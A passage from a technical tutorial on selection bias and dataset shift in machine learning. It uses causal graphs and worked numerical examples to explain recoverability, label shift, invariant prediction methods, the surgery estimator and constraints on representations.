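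Ueland and her co-authors also report a complete reversal, from an adjusted odds ratio of 1.78 to one of 0.75. The evidence for this is weaker, because the analysis that produced the 0.75 also excluded everyone without a recorded body mass index. This second selection alone, before any adjustment, lowered the odds ratio in the scanned group from 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.14) to 0.76. So the scan requirement was enough to hide a positive association, but the apparent protective effect of diabetes was partly due to excluding people with missing measurements.

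The requirement hardly affected the association between body mass index and tears, so one selection rule can distort one relation in a dataset and leave another nearly unchanged. In every design, a five-unit increase in body mass index was associated with about 10% higher odds of a tear. Obesity was about as common among the scanned controls as among the other controls, which suggests that it has a weaker link to the other shoulder conditions.

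COVID-19 testing is an example of selection that many variables can influence. Griffith and his co-authors examined the UK Biobank, a health study with 486,967 participants, of whom 1,410 had data on COVID-19 tests in the April 2020 release. Of the 2,556 characteristics they examined, 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, including medications, air pollution and socio-economic status. Any of these could appear to be related to infection among tested participants merely because of who got a test. The analysis does not show how large the resulting bias was, since nobody knew which untested participants had the disease.

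A simulated study of smoking and infection, in which smoking had no effect, shows how large selection bias can be. Smokers made up 27% of the population but 5% of the sample, roughly as in a published study that had found smoking to be protective. The simulation varied the other selection probabilities, and 40% of the combinations produced an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5. That percentage depends on the range of combinations tested, so it is not the probability that a real study is wrong by this much.

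An association created by selection harms a predictive model mainly when the selection rule changes. Griffith and his co-authors note that a model trained on people tested in London would predict test results well in the North East of England if both regions chose whom to test in the same way. The association could even improve those predictions. The model would do worse on the general population, where the association is absent. A change of selection rule is therefore a kind of dataset shift, and its effect on the model depends on which variables determine selection.

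### Selection on the input and selection on the label

A population of 1,000 cases has a single binary input x. Half the cases have x = 0, and 20% of those are positive (Y = 1). The other half have x = 1, and 80% of those are positive. The table shows the effect of selecting on Y, by keeping every positive case but only a quarter of the negative ones, and of selecting on x, by keeping every case with x = 1 but only a quarter of those with x = 0.

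| Data | x | Positive | Negative | P(Y=1 \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 100 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Population | 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Selected on the label | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Selected on the label | 1 | 400 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Selected on the input | 0 | 25 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Selected on the input | 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |

Selection on the label multiplies the odds of a positive case by four at every value of x, from 0.25 to 1 at x = 0 and from 4 to 16 at x = 1. This changes both conditional probabilities but leaves the odds ratio at 16. A model fitted to this sample would still rank the cases correctly, but its probabilities would be too high for the population. Selection on the input raises the share of cases with x = 1 from 50% to 80% but leaves the conditional probabilities, and therefore the odds ratio, unchanged.

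Selection on the label alone distorts P(y | x), even though S has only one parent in the graph X → Y → S, because Y also depends on influences that the graph leaves out, such as the annotator's mistakes in the photo example. Bareinboim and colleagues call Y a "virtual collider", whose parents are X and these hidden influences. Since S is a descendant of Y, conditioning on S opens a path between X and the hidden influences. In the table, a case with x = 0 needs unusual hidden influences to be positive, so selecting positive cases more often makes such influences more common at x = 0 than at x = 1.

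Selection on the input can also cause problems. The contrast filter on the cow and camel images used only the pixels, so it left P(Y | X) unchanged, but under rule 1 it still made shape and background dependent. A stable P(Y | X) therefore does not imply that the independences among the causes of X are stable. If selection depends on both the background and the label, it makes them dependent, which requires a separate constraint.

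### When selected data are enough

Bareinboim and his co-authors generalise the comparison to any causal graph with a selection variable S. They call P(y | x) *recoverable* if all populations that are compatible with the graph and produce the same selected data have the same P(y | x). In their first theorem, they prove that P(y | x) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if X d-separates Y from S. In that case P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1), so the conditional distribution in the sample is the same as in the population.

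One direction follows from the soundness of d-separation. The other is more surprising, because it means that when the test fails, no calculation will succeed without further assumptions. The table above shows why for selection on the label. A developer who has only the 625 selected cases cannot tell whether they come from a population with conditional probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 that lost three quarters of its negative cases, or from one with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.94 that lost none. Both explanations fit the graph X → Y → S, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

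X can fail to d-separate Y from selection, S, even if neither X nor Y affects S. Suppose that a variable Z, such as age, affects both the input and the chance of entering the data, so that S ← Z → X → Y. X blocks this path, and P(y | x) is recoverable. If another variable W affects both X and Y, then X is a collider on the path S ← Z → X ← W → Y, and conditioning on it connects Y with S. P(y | x) is then no longer recoverable, although the selection process has not changed.

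If a model predicts from a representation φ(X), the same test applies with φ(X) in place of X. The representation may fail the test even when the full input passes, for example if it omits a feature that affects both the label and selection.

Data from outside the sample can make up for a failed test. Suppose a hospital wants the probability of a disease given a shadow on a scan, and its records over-represent older patients. Among people with a shadow, 10% of the young and 50% of the old have the disease. If 80% of the people with a shadow in the records are old, the records give 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If the true share in the population is 40%, the correct answer is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The general formula is

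P(y | x) = sum over c of P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x)

where c is age in this example. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the population. The formula is valid if X and C together d-separate Y from S. The outside source has to record age together with scan results, because it must supply P(c | x). A census, which gives only P(c), is enough under a stricter condition, namely that C by itself separates S from both X and Y.

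When selection depends only on the label, knowing how common each label is in the population can be enough to recover P(y | x). In the graph X → Y → S, Y separates X from S, so P(x | y) is the same in the sample as in the population. In the selected sample above, x = 1 holds for 80% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative ones, as before selection. If we know from an outside source that half the population is positive, Bayes' rule gives the correct value, P(Y=1 | x=1) = (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80, and likewise 0.20 for x = 0.

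Assumptions about the shape of the distributions can also replace outside data. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, prove that some average treatment effects can be recovered where the graphical criteria fail. One of their results covers distributions in which the logarithm of the density is a polynomial, with selection that keeps every case in some region and none outside it. The normal distribution belongs to this family. If we know that a variable is normally distributed, we can extrapolate, because the part of the curve we can see determines the missing part. But the visible part cannot confirm that the missing part has the assumed shape, so that assumption has to come from background knowledge.

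### Selection bias without a causal collider

*A structural approach to selection bias (2004)* argued that the many biases epidemiologists call selection bias have essentially the same causal structure, conditioning on a common effect. Qiu and her co-authors have recently disputed that this covers every case, and define selection bias more broadly as any preferential inclusion that makes P(v | S = 1) differ from P(v). In their example, a government uses a voluntary online survey to estimate how much a free fitness centre improves health. Wealthier people are more likely to respond, and they benefit less because they can already afford to exercise. The survey therefore underestimates the average benefit, even though it need not create any spurious association. The recoverability test still detects the problem, because wealth connects Y with S by affecting both health and selection.

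Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, argues that selection can create a correlation even without causation. Suppose we write π and e in binary and compare their digits position by position, assuming that all four pairs of digits are equally common. If we keep only the positions where the digits are not both 1, then whenever one digit is 1 the other must be 0. This is the coin example with heads and tails exchanged, except that nothing causes the digits of π. Price therefore proposes the wider term "Correlator" for any variable that induces correlations when we hold it fixed. He uses it to argue that some puzzling correlations in quantum physics are effects of selection. That claim is much more contentious, and the example of π and e does not depend on it.

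D-separation still works in this example. We can draw arrows from both digits to S, the joint distribution factorises accordingly, and the rule gives the right answer, although we cannot read the arrows as causal. Deriving a constraint relies on S depending jointly on both variables, whether the dependence is physical or logical.

Selection can also remove a correlation by holding a common cause fixed. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, imagines two rare diseases that both come from defects of the Y chromosome. They are correlated in the population, because only people with a Y chromosome can get either, but not in a clinic that treats only such people. Similarly, shape and background are not correlated in ordinary photographs of cows and camels if the photographs all come from one region. A developer who checked the data would find no correlation between label and background and might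 decide that the marginal constraint was correct. Photographs from a second region would bring the correlation back.

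## Which independences survive each standard kind of shift

In a causal graph, the arrows from the environment variable E mark the shift. For two populations, *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives the exact rule for drawing them. A variable gets an arrow if the function that computes it from its parents differs between the populations, or if the distribution of its unrecorded influences does. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both, so drawing one is again safer when in doubt.

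A variable's distribution can change even if E has no arrow into it. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* describes a graph estimated from the records of several hospitals. In that graph, the hospital (E) affected all fourteen clinical features and the outcome, but it had arrows into only eight of the features: age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests. The other six features differed across hospitals only because variables upstream of them did.

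If the predictors d-separate E from Y in the graph, P(Y | predictors) is a *stable conditional*, meaning that it is the same in every environment the graph covers, including those we have no data from. If the data come from a selected sample, we condition on S as well as the predictors when checking d-separation.

Much of the literature calls such a graph a *selection diagram* and its E-type nodes "selection variables", often written S. They are easy to confuse with the sample-selection variable of the previous section, but their arrows point out of the node instead of into it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that sample selection changes how we gather the data, while dataset shift changes how the data arise. The sample-selection variable equals 1 in every recorded case, whereas pooled data can contain many values of E.

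### Four basic shifts

An input X, a label Y, one arrow between them and one arrow from E can form four graphs.

In *covariate shift*, E → X → Y, the inputs change but the way they determine the label does not. For example, a website might start collecting more photographs of camels but keep the same annotators. Conditioning on X blocks the only path from E to Y, so Y is independent of E given X.

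In *label shift*, the graph is E → Y → X, and some labels become more or less common. For example, a disease may be rarer in a new hospital but look the same in the patients who have it. Conditioning on Y blocks the path from E to X, so X is independent of E given Y, and P(X | Y) is stable. P(Y | X) is not stable, because no conditioning set can block the direct arrow from E to Y.

If the *labelling rule* changes, as when two clinics grade the same scan differently, the graph is E → Y ← X. Y is a collider, so X is independent of E, but dependent on E given Y. The arrow from E to Y makes P(Y | X) change with E.

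If the *measurement* changes, for instance with a new scanner, the graph is E → X ← Y, with X as the collider. Y is independent of E, but a model has to condition on X to predict Y, and this opens the path between Y and E.

| Shift | Graph | Independence | Stable | Not stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | E → X → Y | Y ⊥ E given X | P(Y \| X) | P(X) |
| Label shift | E → Y → X | X ⊥ E given Y | P(X \| Y) | P(Y), P(Y \| X) |
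| Changed labelling rule | E → Y ← X | X ⊥ E | P(X) | P(Y \| X) |
| Changed measurement | E → X ← Y | Y ⊥ E | P(Y) | P(X \| Y), P(Y \| X) |

Only covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) stable, and even then the fitted model may fit the new inputs poorly. Suppose Y = X² and we fit a straight line. The best line has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Castro and colleagues point out that an overly simple model can have this problem, and that a common remedy is to weight each training case by p_new(x)/p_train(x). Like inverse probability weighting, this cannot help with kinds of input absent from the training data.

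A model's risk can change even when P(Y | X) does not. For example, if a model is wrong on 5% of clear images and 30% of blurred ones, its overall error rises with the share of blurred images.

There is no general correction for a changed labelling rule. Unless one knows how the rule changed, someone has to relabel at least part of the data.

### Label shift in numbers

Suppose that a sign on a scan appears in 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that half of the patients in the training data are sick. By Bayes' rule,

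P(sick | sign) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

If the model moves to a screening programme in which 10% of the patients are sick, the correct value is

P(sick | sign) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.33

The sign multiplies the odds of sickness by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in both the training data and the screening programme, because this factor depends only on P(X | Y). The odds rise from 1 to 4.5 in the training data and from 1/9 to 1/2 in the screening programme.

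As with selection on the label, knowing the new prevalence is enough to correct the model. One way is to weight each training case by p_new(y)/p_train(y), which is 0.2 for sick patients and 1.8 for healthy ones. Among 1,000 training patients, 450 sick and 100 healthy ones have the sign. After weighting they count as 90 and 180, so a third of the patients with the sign are sick, as in the new population. Castro and colleagues warn that developers can also cause label shift themselves by rebalancing the classes for training.

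If nobody knows the new prevalence p, we may be able to estimate it from unlabelled scans. The sign should appear in a share 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) of them, so if it appears in 27%, p is 10%. But this calculation assumes the graph is right. Half of the new patients might be sick after all, while a less sensitive scanner shows the sign in only 45% of the sick and 9% of the healthy. The sign would again appear in 27% of scans, but P(sick | sign) would be 0.83 instead of 0.33. We cannot distinguish these two explanations from the share of scans with the sign, so we need to know whether the hospital changed its scanner or its patients.

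### The medical-imaging taxonomy

Castro and colleagues add the patient's true anatomy to the graph as a hidden variable and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. They also distinguish labels that come from the image, such as a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan, from labels that do not, such as a biopsy result. They count a label as coming from the image if editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. This gives five kinds of shift, one of which can occur with either kind of label.

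| Name | Graph | Basic shift | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | E → anatomy → X → Y | Covariate | Y ⊥ E given X |
| Annotation shift | anatomy → X → Y ← E | Labelling rule | X ⊥ E |
| Prevalence shift | E → Y → anatomy → X | Label | X ⊥ E given Y |
| Manifestation shift | Y → anatomy → X, with E → anatomy | Measurement | Y ⊥ E |
| Acquisition shift, label from the image | anatomy → X → Y, with E → X | Covariate | Y ⊥ E given X |
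| Acquisition shift, label from elsewhere | Y → anatomy → X ← E | Measurement | Y ⊥ E |

In *manifestation shift*, the disease affects the body differently, and in *acquisition shift*, the images come from different equipment or protocols. If the graph left out the hidden anatomy, both shifts would appear as E → X ← Y, but they need different treatment. Under acquisition shift alone, P(Y | anatomy) is stable, so processing the images to recover the anatomy can help. Under manifestation shift, even a perfect picture of the anatomy would not give a stable prediction.

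*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences as a common source of covariate shift. That is correct when the label is an outline drawn on the image, but not when it is a biopsy result. If half the patients are sick, P(sick | no sign) is 0.38 with the less sensitive scanner above instead of 0.11, so P(Y | X) is not stable.

Several mechanisms often change together. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained to outline brain tumours on high-resolution research scans, mostly of older patients. A clinic then uses it with a weaker scanner and a different mix of ages. This combines acquisition shift with population shift, but radiologists draw the outlines on the images, so X still separates Y from E. The remaining problem is that the training data included no scans from the weaker type of scanner.

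Other combinations of shifts leave no marginal or conditional independence from E, as when Y → X and E has arrows into both. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift occur together more often than not. A correction for one kind can also fail under another. One way to handle acquisition shift is to train a representation that has the same distribution on every scanner. This is valid under the graph as long as prevalence is constant, because anatomy is then independent of E. If prevalence also changes, anatomy depends on E, and the representation has to lose information about the disease to keep its distribution the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) likewise warns that methods that work well for acquisition shift can fail under prevalence shift.

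### Searching for stable features

Some subsets of an input's features may be stable even if the whole input is not. Suppose someone had recorded the animal's shape in the pasted photographs of cows and camels. Website 1 has equal numbers of the two animals, and its backgrounds match the label 90% of the time. On website 2, 70% of the animals are cows, and the backgrounds match the label 80% of the time. On both, annotators still mislabel one animal in ten. The graph is X_c → Y → A, with arrows from E into X_c and A, where X_c is the shape, Y the label, A the background, and E the website.

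| Predictors | P(label "cow"), website 1 | P(label "cow"), website 2 | Paths from E to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.66 | open through X_c |
| cow shape | 0.90 | 0.90 | blocked |
| sand background | 0.10 | 0.33 | open through X_c and A |
| cow shape and sand background | 0.50 | 0.69 | open through A |

Only shape gives a stable conditional. Adding the background conditions on the collider in E → A ← Y.

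In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues discuss the same structure with blood measurements in mice. They divide a predictor's bias into two parts. *Transfer bias* comes from using a relation that differs in the new environment, and *incomplete-information bias* comes from leaving out useful features. A stable set, which separates E from Y, has no transfer bias, so they choose the stable set with the lowest error on the training data. If the shift is small, accepting some transfer bias in order to use more features may still be better.

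Sometimes stability requires conditioning on an additional feature. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, because the hospital was more likely to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The graph contains asthma → intensive care → death, and E has an arrow into intensive care because admission policies differ. The path from E to death through intensive care is open unless the model conditions on intensive care, which the data did not record.

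### Invariant causal prediction

The searches above start from a graph, whereas *invariant causal prediction* uses stability across environments to find the causes of Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the parents of Y separate it from E if E has no arrow into Y and there is no hidden common cause of Y and its parents.

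1. For every subset of the features, test whether the relation between the subset and Y is the same in all environments.
2. Report the features that belong to every subset that passed.

For linear models, one version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. If each test has a 5% false-rejection rate, the method reports a feature that is not a parent at most 5% of the time. This is because the true set of parents passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the method reports only features in that set. This argument does not require faithfulness.

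With enough photographs from the two websites, only the subset {shape} should pass, so the method reports shape. If each website had equal numbers of cows and camels, the empty set would also pass, because 50% of the labels on both would be "cow". The empty set contains no features, so the method would report nothing. It also reports nothing when there is only one environment, except after an occasional false rejection.

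A hidden common cause can mean that no stable set exists. If an unrecorded variable U affects both X_c and Y, conditioning on X_c opens the path E → X_c ← U → Y, and not conditioning on X_c leaves E → X_c → Y open. There is also no stable set if the annotators differ between websites, because E then has an arrow into Y.

A set of features that is stable across the training environments may fail in the next one. If the training websites differ only in their mix of animals, the subsets {shape} and {shape, background} are both stable. A developer who picked the more accurate subset would choose {shape, background}, which stops working on a website with a different pasting rule. The method of Peters and colleagues reports only shape, because it keeps only what the two subsets have in common.

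Magliacane and colleagues avoid this mistake by reasoning about which graphs fit the data. In this example, the website is independent of the background given the label. If the background were a cause of the label, the label would be a collider between shape and background, and conditioning on it would make the website and background dependent. So the background must be downstream of the label, and a new pasting rule could make it an unsafe predictor. This inference assumes faithfulness and that the new environment does not act directly on the label. Their program uses an automatic theorem prover for such reasoning and abstains if it cannot prove any set of predictors safe. In 2018 it could handle about seven variables on a laptop.

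Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, make a similar point about chest X-rays. If the training hospitals use different equipment but the same imaging protocols, a relation that is stable across all of them may fail under a new protocol, and the developers cannot detect this with the stability test. I-SPEC therefore pools the data, adds E as a column, assumes that nothing causes E, and learns as much of the graph as the independences reveal. The developer then names the mechanisms that may change, and I-SPEC accepts a distribution only if it is stable in every graph that fits.

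### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets of features makes little sense for images, because a single pixel can show an animal in one photograph and grass in the next. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning a representation φ(X) for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among such representations, the goal is to find the one with the lowest total risk.

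With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the mean of Y given φ(X). This mean must therefore be the same in all environments, for every value of φ(X) that occurs in them. If Y has only two values, the mean determines the whole distribution, and the requirement becomes Y ⊥ E given φ(X). On the two websites, a representation of the animal's shape satisfies this requirement, but one that also encodes the background does not.

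For numerical labels the requirement is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X1 and the noise in Y both have variance σ², with σ² = 10 in one environment and 20 in the other:

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The mean of Y given X1 is the same in both environments, so X1 is acceptable for invariant risk minimization. Invariant causal prediction rejects X1 because the error variance differs between the environments.

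The example also shows how much an unstable feature can reduce prediction error within one environment. In the environment with σ² = 10, predicting Y from X1 alone gives a mean squared error of 10, but the best predictor from X1 and X2 has an error of 0.91. If the variance of the noise in X2 then rises to 100, the error of the predictor that uses both features rises to 83, while the error from X1 alone stays at 10.

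Requiring φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment, φ(X) ⊥ E, is a different constraint. It would rule out a representation of shape, which is the right thing to learn, because the share of cows differs between the two websites.

Invariant risk minimization assumes that a useful stable representation exists. Under label shift, none exists unless the input determines the label exactly. In the screening example, P(sick | sign) is 0.82 in one place and 0.33 in the other, and even a constant representation fails because the prevalence differs. When the measurement changes, a constant representation is stable but useless, so the method works only if it finds some part of the input that the change did not affect.

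The method's main guarantee, restated in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), covers linear representations and linear classifiers and also requires sufficiently diverse training environments. With one environment, every representation satisfies the invariance constraint. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) adds that a predictor that uses unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training risk than the intended one. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the best invariant predictor on the training environments may still do poorly on new ones.

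### The surgery estimator

In some graphs the only stable conditional uses no features at all. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give an example in which a model has to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but nobody recorded who smokes. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. The prescription policy differs between hospitals, so the arrows are

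smoking → cancer, smoking → aspirin, cancer → pain, aspirin → pain, E → aspirin

Conditioning on aspirin opens the path E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Conditioning on pain opens it too, because pain is a descendant of aspirin. The only remaining distribution that doesn't vary with E is P(cancer), which gives every patient the same predicted risk.

The *surgery estimator* instead predicts from a hypothetical distribution in which something outside the system sets each patient's aspirin use to its observed value. This removes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from E. In Pearl's notation, do(aspirin) stands for setting aspirin from outside, and

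P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) is proportional to P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

To get a probability, we divide this product by its sum over cancer and no cancer. Both factors are the same in every hospital, and we can estimate them from the training data without knowing who smokes.

In an invented example of the effect, half the patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have cancer, so P(cancer) is 20%. Among patients with cancer, 60% of those on aspirin and 80% of the others have pain. Among patients without cancer, the corresponding rates are 10% and 40%. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and hospital 2 does the reverse.

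| Patients with chest pain | P(cancer \| pain, aspirin use), hospital 1 | P(cancer \| pain, aspirin use), hospital 2 | Surgery estimator, both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| taking aspirin | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| not taking aspirin | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The surgery estimator uses the fact that pain despite aspirin is a stronger sign of cancer, but does not treat aspirin as a sign of smoking. Its probabilities would be correct in a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking, but they are not correct in either hospital here. Within hospital 1, the ordinary conditional predicts better as long as the prescribing policy stays the same.

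For a general graph, the procedure intervenes on every recorded variable with an arrow from E and tries each subset of the remaining features. The existing ID algorithm determines whether each resulting distribution can be computed from the recorded data. Among those that can, the procedure chooses the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this succeeds whenever a stable feature set exists, and also in some graphs, like this one, where only the empty set is stable. If hidden variables make every candidate impossible to compute, the procedure reports failure.

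The estimator also provably has the lowest possible worst-case squared error if it equals an ordinary conditional or does not depend on the variables whose mechanisms change. The aspirin example meets neither condition, since the estimate depends on aspirin.

The estimator can also handle an arrow from E into the label. It then removes P(cancer) as well and predicts from P(pain | cancer, aspirin) alone, which amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand. In the screening example, this gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 in every environment. The prediction is stable, but it is far too high for the screening programme, where the correct probability is 0.33.

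Subbaswamy and colleagues used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals to predict demand from the weather in a season left out of training. They had to guess the causal graph. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests, but the highest in two. In their simulations, ordinary regression did best when the new environment was close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the difference increased.

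Intervening on a variable can also remove more than necessary, because it deletes every arrow into that variable even if only one is unstable. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria describe a more precise alternative that uses counterfactuals, the values that variables would have had under different conditions. Suppose a test result depends on a disease through an unstable arrow, and the two also share a stable hidden cause. Subtracting the disease's contribution from the result leaves a quantity that still carries information about the hidden cause. However, the existing method for computing such quantities assumes linear mechanisms.

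## Constraints for an attribute whose link to the label changes

Searching for stable features is hard when the features are pixels, but developers often do record the attribute A, such as the background of each photograph. Kaur and colleagues use the recorded attribute to constrain the representation φ(X). Their graph has the arrows

X_c → Y, X_c → X, A → X

and may also have a link between A and Y whose strength differs between environments. The correct constraint depends on where that link comes from. A and Y may be unrelated, Y may cause A, a hidden variable may cause both, or both may affect which cases enter the data.

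### From the causal features to the representation

The model computes φ(X) from the image, which gives the chain A → X → φ(X). Conditioning on the label or the environment does not block this chain, so the graph does not imply that φ(X) is independent of A. An unconstrained network's representation will therefore usually depend on the background.

The graph implies independences for X_c, and Kaur and colleagues impose them on φ(X) as a filter. A representation that contained only information about the animal's shape would satisfy every independence that shape does, so one that violates any of them must contain other information. The final prediction is a function of φ(X), so it satisfies the constraint too.

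For a general graph, they first check whether X_c and the attribute are separated without any conditioning. If not, they try conditioning on each subset of the other recorded variables, including the label.

The method also assumes that there is no arrow from A to Y or from A to X_c. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the second arrow is present. A model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and the attribute is the reviewer's sentiment. Very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. In that case, sentiment directly affects a causal feature, and no conditioning set can d-separate two variables joined by an arrow.

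### Four relations between attribute and label

**When A and Y are unrelated**, the only path between shape and background is X_c → X ← A, which the collider X blocks. Conditioning on Y does not open the path, because Y is not a descendant of X. Both the marginal constraint, φ(X) ⊥ A, and the label-conditional constraint, φ(X) ⊥ A | Y, are therefore correct. The path through X is also blocked in the other cases, so only their additional paths matter.

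**Y causes A.** This is the case in the pasted collection. Conditioning on Y blocks the additional path, the chain X_c → Y → A, so the label-conditional constraint is correct. The marginal constraint is wrong because 82% of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 18% of those on sand. A representation that depends only on shape would have to carry no information about shape to satisfy it.

**A hidden variable U causes both the label Y and the attribute A.** Veitch and colleagues suggest that book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and that book buyers may also be more generous with "helpful" votes. Product type is then the U that links sentiment (A) to helpfulness (Y). This adds the path X_c → Y ← U → A. Y is a collider, so it blocks this path unless we condition on it. The marginal constraint is therefore correct and the label-conditional one is wrong.

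Suppose that half of the photographs come from an album called Farm and half from one called Desert. Each album has equal numbers of cows and camels. The background is grass in every Farm picture and sand in every Desert picture. A careless annotator writes "cow" if the animal is a cow or the album is Farm. In symbols, Y = (X_c or U) and A = U. Each row of the table represents a quarter of the photographs.

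| Album U | Shape X_c | Background A | Label Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | cow | grass | cow |
| Farm | camel | grass | cow |
| Desert | cow | sand | cow |
| Desert | camel | sand | camel |

Half of the animals on each background are cows, so shape and background are marginally independent. But among the photographs labelled "cow", half of the animals on grass and all of those on sand are cows.

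Besides wasting information, imposing the label-conditional constraint here would allow a model to rely on the background. The rule "cow shape or grass background" predicts every label in the table correctly, so its output never varies within a label and it satisfies the constraint. If another website had sand in the Farm pictures and grass in the Desert ones, this rule would be wrong about every camel, which is half of the photographs. A model that uses only shape can do no better than guess the labels of the camels, but its error is 25% on both websites.

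Selection into a dataset can depend on both the label Y and the attribute A. Veitch and colleagues describe a dataset of only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, the dataset links genre to rating. This selection adds the path X_c → Y → S ← A. Selection opens the path at the collider S, but conditioning on Y blocks it, so the label-conditional constraint is correct.

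### Several links at once

Real data may combine these mechanisms. If Y causes A and selection depends on both, conditioning on Y blocks both additional paths. If Y causes A and the two also share a hidden cause U, neither constraint is correct, because the chain X_c → Y → A is open unless we condition on Y, and conditioning on Y opens the path X_c → Y ← U → A.

Suppose the creator gives the Farm and Desert photographs new backgrounds. In a random half of the cases, the background follows the label (grass for "cow", sand for "camel"), and in the other half it follows the album as before. The probability that the animal is a cow is then 0.60 on grass and 0.33 on sand. Among photographs labelled "cow", this probability is 0.60 on grass and 1 on sand. Shape and background are therefore dependent both marginally and given the label. If the album had been recorded, conditioning on both the label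 and the album would block both paths. Without that record, the graph gives no constraint that a developer can impose. A hidden common cause combined with selection has the same result, because blocking the path through S requires conditioning on Y.

When a data set has several attributes, each with its own link to the label, Kaur and colleagues derive a separate constraint for each. If the label determines the background but is unrelated to the weather, φ(X) should be independent of the weather, and independent of the background given the label. X_c satisfies both constraints, so they don't conflict.

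### When the causal features also vary between environments

So far X_c has had the same distribution in every environment. If one website has more cows than another, E has an arrow into X_c as well as into A, and the path X_c ← E → A is open in pooled data.

Suppose website 1 has 80% cows and 80% grass backgrounds, website 2 has 20% of each, and on both sites the background is unrelated to the animal. The websites contribute equally many photographs. In the pooled data, 68% of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 32% of those on sand. Conditioning on the label isn't enough to remove this dependence. If annotators get one label in ten wrong, 95% of the animals labelled "cow" on grass are actually cows, compared with 81% on sand. Within each website, however, the animal's shape and the background are independent.

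Adding E to the conditioning set blocks the new path and opens no other, because E is not a collider on any path between X_c and A. Kaur and her co-authors show that the same holds if E and X_c are linked by a common cause or by selection. They therefore recommend conditioning on E whenever it is unclear whether X_c varies with it. This choice affected accuracy in some of their experiments. However, conditioning on E leaves fewer cases in each comparison, and an environment in which every background is grass contributes nothing.

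| Link between A and Y | Additional path | Marginal | Label-conditional | Correct if X_c varies with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | correct | correct | given E, or given Y and E |
| Y causes A | X_c → Y → A | wrong | correct | given Y and E |
| Hidden common cause | X_c → Y ← U → A | correct | wrong | given E |
| Selection on both | X_c → Y → S ← A | wrong | correct | given Y and E |
| Y causes A, and hidden common cause | both of the above paths for these links | wrong | wrong | none |

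The ordinary photographs of cows and camels, in which the region affects both shape and background, belong in the first row, with E standing for the region. Veitch and colleagues do not allow for such a common cause of X_c and A. They acknowledge that when one exists, their method would discard more information than necessary.

### An objection to matching within classes

Many methods have no separate attribute and instead require φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, so that images with the same label have the same distribution of representations in every environment. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) had already objected in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that this constraint is wrong if the causal features vary between environments even within a label, as when people in different places write the same digit differently.

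The counterexample has two recorded numbers, x1 = x_c + α and x2 = α. For example, x1 could be a thermometer reading with an error α that depends on the site, and x2 a record of that error. The label is 1 if x_c is at least 0. Within each label, x_c is spread evenly over the range shown.

| Environment | α | x_c if Y = 1 | x_c if Y = 0 | x1 if Y = 1 | x1 if Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
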